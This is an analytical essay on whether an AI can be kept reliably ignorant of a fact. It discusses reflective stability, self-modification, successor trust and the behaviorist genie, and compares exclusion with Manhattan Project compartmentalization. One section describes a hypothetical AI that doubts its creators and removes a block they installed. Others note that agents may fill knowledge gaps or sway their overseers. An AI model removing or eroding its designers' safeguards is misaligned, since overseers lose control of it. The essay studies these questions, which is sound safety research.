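*Reflective stability*, a wiki article on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes this property from a weaker one, reflective consistency. It gives the example of a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan it expects to turn out well enough. A satisficer is reflectively consistent because it will approve of building another satisficer. But it may also approve of building a maximizer, which always looks for the best plan, if it expects the results to be good enough. A reflectively stable agent would build only successors that resemble it in the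 relevant respect. An agent that cares only about paperclips is reflectively stable because it will try to build only other agents that care about paperclips.

The weaker property is not enough to preserve an exclusion. Suppose an AI doesn't mind whether its successors know about 333, and each new version has a 1% chance of losing the exclusion. The exclusion then has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of surviving 100 versions and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. The first version without the exclusion could learn the fact in a second and pass it on to all later versions.

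### The argument that the gap will close

The argument against stability goes like this:

1. Most facts bear on many others, so the excluded knowledge would help the agent achieve its goals.
2. A capable agent can notice that the knowledge is missing.
3. It can alter itself or build a successor.
4. So it will fill the gap.

The last step assumes that agents tend to improve themselves when they can. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the best-known reasons for expecting this. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) describes somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. This person could drive in circles forever without ending up anywhere better, and others could make money from the habit. Markets and natural selection tend to remove such weaknesses only when rivals already exploit them. A self-improving AI would also look for weaknesses nobody has exploited yet,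 and would have an incentive to remove them unless that took too many resources. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) likewise treats any irrationality in a system as an opportunity for self-improvement.

An exclusion need not be a weakness of this kind if the mathematician knows about it, because they can refuse all bets on the excluded facts. They then lose only what the knowledge would have earned them. If they accepted such bets, anyone who can divide by 3 could sell them worthless tickets that pay out only if 333 is prime.

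That amount depends on the subject, so the first premise holds more for some subjects than for others. Arbital suggests that an AI could do without any model of distant alien civilizations with little harm to its other beliefs, since nobody has ever seen aliens. An AI that could not model people would do much worse, because people affect nearly everything on Earth that it might want to predict.

The second premise is true of 333, because the mathematician knows the status of the numbers around it and would notice the gap. It is less clearly true when a whole subject is missing, as with the physician who knows no oncology. Noticing a gap also doesn't always make someone want to fill it. For example, most people know they have never read their sister's diary and don't try to read it.

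As for the third premise, some systems can't alter themselves, and others can't do it well. According to *Preference stability*, a less advanced agent might not understand what changes to itself would do. This protects an exclusion only while the agent stays less advanced. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, recommend asking what an agent would want to change even if its developers think they have ruled out self-modification. They also point out that an agent could lose a safeguard by influencing the people in charge of it.

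Yudkowsky's worry about substitutes doesn't depend on the second or third premise. If ordinary learning produces a quantity that serves the same function as a model of the basement, the AI loses its ignorance without noticing a gap or deciding to remove anything. A block that covers only explicit models of the basement would still be in place. To prevent this, the AI would have to watch for substitutes and object to them, which it would do only if it cared about staying ignorant.

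### Ignorance as something an agent values

An agent that values remaining ignorant has the same reason to keep that value as it has to keep any other. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he knows he would then kill people, and he judges that outcome by his current values, even though he would no longer mind it after taking the pill. In the same way, an agent that values not knowing whether 333 is prime would reject a change that would lead it to find out.

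The article's title is Yudkowsky's term for any way agents can differ while each wants to stay as it is. If agents can differ in curiosity this way, a curious agent and one that values its ignorance of 333 could be equally capable, and neither would want to become like the other. The first three steps of the argument could then be true and its conclusion still false.

Omohundro's position allows for this. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) describes the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions as exceptions AIs whose goal is to stay limited or unintelligent. However, the reply does not show how to give an AI such a value, and it does not apply to an agent that merely has a gap in its knowledge. A mathematician who thinks there is a one in three chance that 333 is prime, and has no wish to remain ignorant,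 expects to gain by checking.

Even an agent that keeps its values may not stay ignorant. Suppose an AI counts it as a loss of 100 if it or any successor learns the fact about 333, and that knowing the fact would improve each answer to a nearby question by 0.01. It will stay ignorant as long as it expects fewer than 10,000 such questions. A successor with exactly the same values might expect a million questions. It would then learn the fact, because it would expect to gain 10,000 and lose only 100 by doing so.

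A designer could raise the penalty to a billion, but then a one-in-a-million risk of discovering the fact by accident would count as a loss of 1,000, the value of 100,000 improved answers. The AI might refuse to do any arithmetic that involved such a risk. The penalty therefore has to be larger than any benefit the AI or its successors will ever expect, yet small enough that they still answer nearby questions, and the range that meets both conditions could be narrow or empty.

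The value must also cover the right agents. Someone who declines a test for Huntington's disease may be content for their doctor to know the result. An AI that cared only about its own ignorance would not object to building a successor that knew about 333.

Omohundro lists three odd cases in which an agent might change its goals. In one, storing the goals takes up a lot of space, and the agent deletes parts that it doesn't expect to use. He considers this unlikely, but it is a problem for an AI whose goals include avoiding an excluded subject. If the AI never comes across the subject, that part of its goals will seem to have no use.

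Another case, which he credits to Carl Shulman, concerns deterrence. An agent deliberately binds itself by changing its values. It gives itself a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating leaves it worse off, and lets others see that it has done so. It might also give itself an aversion to learning something if others could exploit the knowledge.

### Ulysses and his crew

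The philosopher Jon Elster made self-binding a distinct subject in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In the *Odyssey*, the Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths. Ulysses wants to hear it, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. Elster sees this as a way for people who know they are weak to behave sensibly. He defines binding oneself as carrying out one decision now to make it more likely that one will carry out another later. He adds that the first decision must set something going in the outside world, so merely resolving to do something doesn't count.

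An AI that can edit its own code blurs this last distinction. Its code is part of the world it can act on, so it could edit that code to make a resolution more binding, like Ulysses's rope. But unlike Ulysses, who could not untie himself, the AI might be able to undo the change later.

Ulysses's crew are a better model for an exclusion than Ulysses, because he hears the song and the rope only keeps him from acting on it. The crew row past with wax in their ears and never learn what the Sirens sing, although the Sirens offer to tell passing sailors everything that happens on earth. Ulysses put the wax there, but the men's hands were free enough to row, so any of them could presumably have taken it out. They left it in because he had told them about the danger beforehand.

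A sailor who slept through the explanation and woke up unable to hear would probably take the wax out at once to see what was wrong. He has the same wax as the others, but unlike them he doesn't endorse the limit it imposes. The argument against stability works well against a limit like his. It works against the others' only if they stop believing in the danger or decide that the song is worth it.

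Elster later became more cautious about applying self-binding to groups. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he accepted the objection that people who write constitutions are usually trying to bind others, such as their opponents or later generations. A designer who installs an exclusion in an AI is also binding someone else. The AI can come to endorse the limit, as the crew did, but the designer can't do that for it.

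### An AI with a crude picture of minds

The behaviorist genie, an AI that may model minds only in approved ways, is the most developed proposal for a useful exclusion. The restriction is meant to protect real and simulated people, stop the AI from modeling distant superintelligences, and make self-improvement harder. Arbital presents it as one of the few candidates for an AI limited enough to be safer to build but still capable of something momentous.

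Arbital describes two kinds of design. In the first, the AI may be able to modify itself, but it detects when a problem is turning into one about minds and handles that problem with approved models only. This would require several things that nobody has:

- A test that picks out computations which are certainly not people. It must have no loopholes, but must also pass enough harmless computations for the AI to be able to think.
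- A class of models of human beings that is clearly safe, and a reliable way to tell whenever the AI is trying to model a human. This includes modeling anything that humans partly affect.
- A way to recognize attempts to model a distant civilization, and either stop them or remove the incentive for them.
- A reflectively stable way to support any of these.

In the second design, the AI doesn't improve itself. Its developers understand all its algorithms and have shaped it to have little ability to model people. This avoids relying on what the AI would choose, but humans have to monitor it. If they must approve each new subject before the AI may model it, they can withhold approval for some subjects. Arbital warns that the AI might try to open a new area of human modeling every second. If each check took a minute, 60 people would have to be on duty at any time.

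Both designs leave most other problems in building a safe genie unsolved. They also rule out some obvious ways of teaching an AI what people want, since that involves understanding people. One commenter on the proposal doubted that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety. The commenter also thought that an AI that became dangerous as soon as it began thinking about people must have a deep flaw that would cause trouble in some other way.

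The restriction also has mixed effects on stability. It limits how well the AI understands itself, which makes it less likely to find its own gaps and less able to rewrite itself. But an agent can protect its values only if it can tell which changes would preserve them. A genie with a poor model of its own mind could want its successors to share the restriction and still approve one that lacked it.

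### Doubts about who installed the block

The forum post *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that exclusions are probably only "metastable". In physics, a metastable state lasts until something disturbs it enough, like water that stays liquid below freezing until someone shakes the bottle. The post discusses a proposal, which it attributes to Yudkowsky, to stop an early superintelligence with one narrow task from thinking about distant superintelligences. The fear is that the distant superintelligences could influence the AI without contact, because the AI would work out what they might do and respond to that.

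In the post's scenario, an AI has been given benevolent values toward humanity and is slightly more intelligent than its creators. It reads Vernor Vinge's story *True Names*, in which hackers pursue a criminal whose slow replies suggest that he may not be on Earth, and realizes it can't take its own creators' identity for granted. It then notices that something interferes whenever it tries to think about distant superintelligences in relation to its values. The block looks like a well-meant precaution by its creators, but a hostile superintelligence posing as them might have installed the same block to avoid detection. Because the AI cares about the real humanity, it feels obliged to find out which explanation is true, and it removes the block.

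The AI here starts out with a blind spot it did not choose. Its designers gave it good values, but they did not make it value staying ignorant.

Finding the block is also only weak evidence that the AI's apparent creators are impostors. Suppose the AI starts with a credence of one in a thousand that they are, and thinks that impostors would certainly install such a block and honest creators would do so half the time. After finding the block, its credence should be about one in 500. Whether this justifies removing the block depends on the risk of doing so, since if the creators are honest, removal exposes the AI to what they feared. The scenario works only if even a slight suspicion outweighs that risk, or if the AI has other grounds for doubt.

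The suspicion that leads the AI to remove the block is a thought about distant superintelligences, so the block has already partly failed by the time the AI becomes suspicious. A block might allow that thought and prevent only detailed models of such superintelligences, but then the AI could perhaps also think through why its creators would want the block.

The post's author gives only one scenario and grants that there are many obvious and valid objections to generalizing from it. The author would prefer to make the AI able to resist such influence, but has no idea how. Still, the scenario identifies a real weakness in limits that an agent accepts only because it trusts whoever set them. The agent will stop accepting such a limit if it loses that trust, and an AI that learns more about its origins may come to trust its creators less. Designers could reduce the danger by explaining the limit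 in advance, as Ulysses did, although an AI that suspected impostors might not believe the explanation.

### What successors inherit

An agent that endorses its limit still has to make sure that its successors keep it. If a successor is more intelligent, the agent can't check this by predicting everything the successor will do, because then it would already be as intelligent. It has to rely on more abstract reasoning about how the successor works. MIRI's *New report* (2015) calls this the Vingean principle. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where much of this work took place.)

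In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found that such reasoning runs into an obstacle in logic. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, explain it with a simple kind of agent. The agent has a safe default, such as doing nothing, and departs from it only if one of its components supplies a proof that another action is at least as good. Replacing itself with a successor counts as one more action. To approve a successor of the same design, the agent has to know that whatever the successor proves is true. If the agent reasons in a formal theory T and the successor in T′, then T must prove, for the relevant statements φ,

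(T′ proves φ) → φ

If both use the same theory, which is the natural choice, the agent can't justify even an obviously safe rewrite. When φ is "0 = 1", the formula amounts to T proving that it will never prove a contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed that a theory of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares call this problem the Löbian obstacle, after a related theorem by Martin Löb.

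Assuming that the successor is trustworthy leads to a different failure. Suppose an agent wants somebody to press a button eventually, but doesn't care when. It reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, its successor will either press it or find a good argument that it will still get pressed later. The agent concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it waits. Every successor reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed.

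One partial solution gives each successor a slightly weaker theory than its predecessor, but an agent that starts seven levels up can justify only seven rewrites. A better one allows unlimited rewrites if the statements to be trusted have roughly the form "a checkable condition holds up to every time *t*". Fallenstein and Soares give the example "up to time *t*, the AI does not destroy the world". The statement "up to time *t*, no version of the AI has printed the sentence '333 is not prime'" has the same form.

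Demski and colleagues study agents that reason with probabilities, to which Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. Committing in advance to pay is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 on average, so the agent pays even after seeing heads. Such an agent would have less need than Ulysses to be tied up, because if it would have committed beforehand not to look at something, it doesn't look, even if looking now seems worthwhile.

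Demski and colleagues prove that an agent which chooses its whole policy at once in this way never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof assumes fairness, meaning that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behavior. An agent that values ignorance for its own sake violates this assumption, because it cares whether it knows about 333 even when knowing wouldn't change its behavior. The theorem could still apply if the designer only wanted to keep the fact from getting out. Even then, the agent might be indifferent to modifying itself, like the satisficer. The researchers call their results sketches, and they doubt that a desirable property will generally persist in isolation, since whatever makes the agent keep it must persist too.

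This work concerns whether an agent that already has certain goals can trust its successors to pursue them. It doesn't give an agent a reason to value a restraint, and MIRI's report concedes that real agents are unlikely to rely entirely on proofs.

Another approach requires each new version of the agent to pass a check first, so it depends less on what the agent wants. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) developed tools for verifying that a system always satisfies some safety property, even if it can replace itself, including the mechanism that does the replacing. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes that every change a program makes to itself should come with a proof, so that people can still prove things about the whole system.

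Both require someone to specify the property precisely. That is feasible for "never prints this sentence", but much harder for "never comes to know this fact in any form". A successor that remembers only that 333 chairs go into three equal rows would pass the first test.

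## Compartmentalization in secret weapons programs

A designer who can't rely on one reasoner to stay ignorant could divide the work among many and give none of them all the premises. Organizations do this through compartmentalization, giving each person only the information their task requires. The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, did this on an enormous scale. If the project counts as a single reasoner, it knew what it was making, but most of the people in it did not. For them, the target conclusion was that they were helping to build an atomic bomb, and the nearby questions were the ones they had to answer to do their jobs.

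### Groves's rule and its exceptions

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the US Army, wanted each worker to know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* shows that the Army applied this rule to plans and materials as well as conversation. It divided up plant blueprints so that nobody who saw one part could tell much about the whole. It also told manufacturers not to make and assemble an item in the same place, and had plant managers split orders for raw materials among several suppliers. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where one plant separated uranium with electromagnets, officials gave the workers a plausible but false account of the process and its product.

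Groves said that rank alone entitled nobody to information, but some people needed to know the project's overall purpose. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, leading scientists and engineers wore white badges and generally knew that the goal was a bomb. Construction workers and junior engineers, with red or blue badges, knew only what their work required. Congress had to approve the money. In 1944, when the project was expected to need at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, the secretary of war briefed three House leaders and four senators, who got the funds approved without telling most of their colleagues what the money was for.

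The largest exception was Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, held a weekly colloquium on the laboratory's work because he thought the scientists needed to exchange ideas to solve difficult problems. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* recounts that Groves complained of too much talk about the project as a whole, and that Oppenheimer replied that the meetings boosted morale. They compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and other sites' engineering details, although Los Alamos needed this information.

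Groves and Oppenheimer also met Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago, to agree on what the two laboratories could tell each other. Their agreement of June 1943 listed the permitted subjects and named the people who could discuss them. Within one mind, the router would have to do the same job of keeping fragments apart. The three men could write the agreement because they already knew what both laboratories were doing.

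### Half a million people and 1,500 leaks

In June 1944 the Manhattan Project employed 125,310 people. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimates that it had hired about 485,000 by August 1945, though this may count some people twice. The difference comes from high turnover. Construction at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, lost an average of 20% of its workers a month. As a result, more people saw some part of the project, but each had less time to collect clues.

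The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* quotes the Army's official history of the project. Agents investigated more than 1,500 cases in which classified information had reached someone without authorization, or about one for every 300 people hired. They also handled about 100 cases of suspected espionage and 200 of suspected sabotage. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental.

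These figures don't show how many workers knew the purpose. A worker who guessed correctly and kept quiet did not appear in the files, while one who repeated a classified number without understanding it might have counted as a leak. The figures also don't measure deliberate disclosure. In *Why spy?*, Wellerstein (2015) names three Soviet spies who worked at Los Alamos and points out that Groves's security forces caught no spies there.

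### Who worked out the purpose

Wartime records contain a few cases of people who learned something they weren't supposed to know. In late 1943, Tennessee newspapers reported a remark by the head of the state's draft service that the Clinton Engineer Works, the official name of the Oak Ridge site, was secretly making a weapon that might end the war. The National Counterintelligence Center doesn't say how he knew. The project's requests to keep key workers out of the army may have given him a clue, or someone may have told him.

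A Washington Post columnist found out about a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State. Congressman Albert Engel heard rumors of waste and, in February 1945, insisted on seeing the sites before approving more money. Neither is recorded as having worked out the project's purpose. Its size was very hard to hide, but people could infer little about its purpose from its size alone.

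Most other accounts come from interviews and memoirs, often given decades later, when everybody knew the answer. People who guessed correctly also have a better story than people who never wondered. Subject to those cautions, the best examples involve scientists.

- Katharine Way, who had a doctorate in nuclear physics, heard rumors of a big project in Chicago. As Wellerstein recounts, she telephoned her former supervisor, John Wheeler, and talked her way into a job there.
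- The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote in his 1976 memoir that he borrowed a guidebook to New Mexico from his university library after receiving an invitation to work there. The borrowers' slip had the names of physicists who had recently vanished from the campus, so he knew where they had gone.
- In a story that appeared in print decades later, two physicists interviewed Chien-Shiung Wu for war work at Columbia University and finally asked whether she knew what they were doing. She replied that if they wanted to keep it from her, they should have cleaned the blackboards.

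*Los Alamos From Below*, by the physicist Richard Feynman, describes a smaller deduction by a non-scientist. Feynman and his colleagues in Princeton had orders not to buy tickets to Albuquerque at the local station. He reasoned that if everyone else obeyed, one ticket would attract no attention, so he bought his there. The man at the counter had been handling crates addressed to Albuquerque for weeks and said, "Oh, so all this stuff is for you!" He had connected the crates with Feynman's trip, which the project was trying to prevent, but nothing about either pointed to a bomb.

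Many people with far more contact with the project did not work out its purpose. The operators of the uranium-separating machines at Oak Ridge, mostly young women just out of high school, watched meters and adjusted dials. They had the readings, the size of the plant and the cover story to go on. Celia Klemski, a secretary at the project's headquarters, took down orders from generals, including some that were not in code. She said she knew only that the work helped the war effort.

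Margaret Johnson, who had a degree in mathematics, lived near Los Alamos before she joined its team of human computers, who did calculations by hand. She recalled that everyone in the area knew about the secret government project but not what it was for. Her account appears in *Trinity by the Numbers*, by the historian Nicholas Lewis (2021), which draws on interviews from long after the war.

Knowing how to interpret documents therefore mattered more than having access to them. Wu could learn more from a blackboard than Klemski could from months of orders because she already knew the physics. Most of the workers who stayed ignorant lacked premises, like Zoe, who can't tell whether there is a silent dog in the yard. Their ignorance doesn't show that a reasoner can hold all the premises and miss an easy conclusion.

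### The operators who learned what their numbers meant

The closest thing to a test of how much ignorance hindered the work took place in the Los Alamos computing group. The group used machines that added, multiplied and sorted numbers on punched cards to predict how bomb designs would behave. The operators were mainly soldiers with technical training, and at first nobody told them what the numbers represented. Feynman took charge of the group's calculations in January 1945. He thought the secrecy was the main reason for its slow progress, so Oppenheimer got him permission to explain the project to the operators.

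Feynman remembered a "complete transformation" in which the operators began working nights without supervision and invented better procedures. He said they had finished three problems in the nine months before the talk and nine in the three months after it, which would make them nine times as fast. *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project* (Lewis and Archer, 2021) contains figures that can be used to check his account.

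| Source | Earlier output | Later output |
|---|---|---|
| Feynman | 3 problems in 9 months | 9 problems in 3 months |
| Archer | Less than 1 problem a month | 12 problems from April to July 1945 |
| Lewis | 8 problems by the end of 1944 | 17 problems in 1945 |

Feynman's later rate is correct, since 12 problems in four months is also three a month. His earlier rate looks too low. The machines arrived in April 1944, so eight problems by the end of the year is about 0.9 a month, which makes the improvement a little over threefold instead of ninefold.

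The talk can't account for all of that gain either. Machines that could multiply three numbers at once, or divide, came into use in November 1944. Feynman had also replaced a supervisor who he thought had become too fascinated by the machines to manage anyone. Archer attributes much of the gain to running up to three problems at once on cards of different colors, which left fewer machines idle. This increased the number of problems finished without speeding up each one by as much. But according to Lewis, the operators devised the colored cards after they learned the purpose of their work, so the talk may have helped indirectly.

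It also isn't clear which part of the talk mattered. The operators learned that they were helping to fight the war, which probably made them work harder. They also learned what the numbers meant, which could have helped them find better methods. For example, shortly before the first bomb test, they realized that an error on one card at first affected only the cards near it, so they could recalculate a small deck around the error while the full deck kept running.

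The human computers never got such an explanation. In a 1944 race, they still kept up with the machines for about two days before tiring. Their supervisor had broken each problem into steps such as "add these two numbers", so they could do the work accurately without knowing its purpose. The punched-card operators also changed the steps.

### Szilard's complaint and Groves's defence

The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by eighteen months. He said scientists had failed to realize they could produce enough uranium-235, the form needed for a bomb, because "the two two's were in a different compartment". The same failure occurs in a fragmented mind, which can access each premise but never both at once.

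The figure of eighteen months cannot be verified, because no one can rerun the war without the rule. Szilard was not a neutral witness, since Groves disliked him and at worst suspected him of being an enemy agent, according to the Department of Energy. But others complained too. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month and said the policy was like working with "three hands tied behind your back". James Franck conceded in September 1945 that the Army had been right to insist on secrecy, but said it had wasted talent and precious time.

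Groves thought the rule sped up the project by making people "stick to their knitting". He wrote that the project existed to make a particular product, not to satisfy anyone's curiosity. This is partly an argument about attention, like Friedman's reason for ignoring the passers-by while counting windows. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, adds that Groves saw the scientists' work as one of many critical components. A rule that slowed the physicists could still have been worthwhile if it kept engineers and suppliers on schedule. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* notes that secrecy also hid cost overruns. The project eventually cost about $2 billion, compared with an early estimate of $400 million.

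Feynman's story about Oak Ridge is the clearest example of harm from compartmentalization. The plant's staff had trouble measuring their uranium, so the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting, against Army policy. He saw workers moving a tank of uranium solution and learned they planned to handle the purified material the same way. The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and was sure the plant would never hold that much, but it didn't know that a far smaller amount could start a deadly chain reaction in water.

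Los Alamos calculated safe limits and sent Feynman to deliver them. An officer told him to give the staff the rules without the physics. Feynman answered that the staff couldn't follow the rules without understanding the reasons, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility unless they were told. A colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed. The engineers then redesigned the plant and set up groups to make their own calculations.

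Feynman recalled this about thirty years later and may have embellished it. Still, it shows how a related question can depend on an excluded fact. Answering "Is this tank safe?" required some of the same physics as the bomb, though it looks like a question about plumbing. The people who had divided up the information didn't know enough physics to notice the connection.

### What outsiders inferred

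Some people outside the project worked out parts of the secret from public sources, or from gaps in them. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov had helped discover a form of nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms, in 1940. In early 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant, he noticed that foreign journals had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that the research had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to build a uranium bomb "without delay".

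Flyorov was right about the Americans. In April 1940, American scientists had set up a committee that persuaded most of their colleagues to withhold such papers. But he could infer from their silence only that others were probably working on a bomb, not how to make one. He also wasn't Moscow's only source, because Soviet spies had been reporting on British bomb research since 1941.

American censors worried about giving the same kind of clue. Groves at first resisted a plan to ask newspapers not to mention atomic energy, because he feared it might do more harm than good. The request, which went to all editors and broadcasters in June 1943, listed uranium and plutonium among the forbidden subjects, along with elements that had much less to do with the bomb, such as hafnium and ytterbium. Near Hanford, the censors allowed some local news about the site, because total silence about a project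 that had displaced so many people would have attracted more attention.

In March 1944 the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* published "Deadline", a story by Cleve Cartmill about a bomb made with uranium-235. Counterintelligence agents questioned Cartmill and his editor, John W. Campbell. Both said the science came from material published before the war, and the agents found no leak. Campbell later claimed he had persuaded the agents that banning such stories would itself alert readers, but this rests on his account alone. Investigators had found something similar in 1943, after several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the enormous energy in uranium-235. The ministers had got the idea from a pamphlet by a Bible college in Chicago. In both cases, people drew on public knowledge about uranium and did not necessarily know that anyone was building a bomb.

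Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb was possible, but not how to make one. The Nth Country Experiment, run between 1964 and 1967 at the weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, tested how hard it was to work that out from unclassified publications. The laboratory asked three physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience to design a bomb. When they wanted to do an experiment, they described it, and experienced designers told them the likely result. The physicists produced a design, and experts reportedly told them afterwards that it would have worked. They built nothing, and the laboratory classified what they wrote, although they had started from public sources.

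The *Progressive* case of 1979 centered on the same issue. The journalist Howard Morland wrote an article for *The Progressive* magazine about how the hydrogen bomb works, using published material, plant tours and interviews with people in the industry. The government argued that the law could treat his conclusions as secret even if he had derived them from public information. A federal judge blocked publication in March. In September a newspaper printed a letter from another amateur with similar information, so the government dropped the case and the magazine published the article.

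The court order kept Morland from publishing his conclusions for six months, but it couldn't make him forget them or stop others from reading the same sources. Morland and the Livermore physicists each had training or time, a definite question, and permission to look anywhere in the public record. Dial operators at Oak Ridge had none of these and were also ordered not to ask questions.

### How far an organization resembles a mind

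Hundreds of thousands of people did useful work on the Manhattan Project without knowing its purpose. The project kept them ignorant by limiting the clues they saw, the tasks they had and the time they spent on the project. Two workers at different sites couldn't combine what they knew unless they met or wrote to each other. Censors read the mail at Los Alamos, and the Atomic Heritage Foundation notes that nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission.

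These workers are an imperfect model for an exclusion, because the nearby questions they had to answer were usually narrow and prepared by someone else. When the questions became harder, as with the safety of the Oak Ridge plant, the Army had to give the staff some of the missing knowledge. The project as a whole was also never ignorant, because Groves and Oppenheimer had to know what the parts were for to divide and coordinate the work. An exclusion has to keep the whole reasoner ignorant, including whatever part does the coordinating.

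A single mind also lacks the project's fences and censors. Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos spy, said in his 1950 confession that he had set up "two separate compartments" in his mind, one for his friendships and one for spying. "I could forget the other compartment and still rely on it," he said in a passage quoted by Wellerstein. He expected the second compartment to take over if a conversation became dangerous, much like a monitor. But he knew what was in both, and eventually told his interrogator.

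A designer could build a reasoner from parts that exchange only approved messages, which would give it some of the separation that the project got from distance and guards. Someone would still have to approve the messages. That person could stay outside the reasoner, like a router between fragments, but would have to recognize every combination of harmless-looking messages that would reveal the target. The officers at Oak Ridge missed a dangerous connection between a tank of liquid and the physics of the bomb, even though the people they supervised reasoned no faster than they did.
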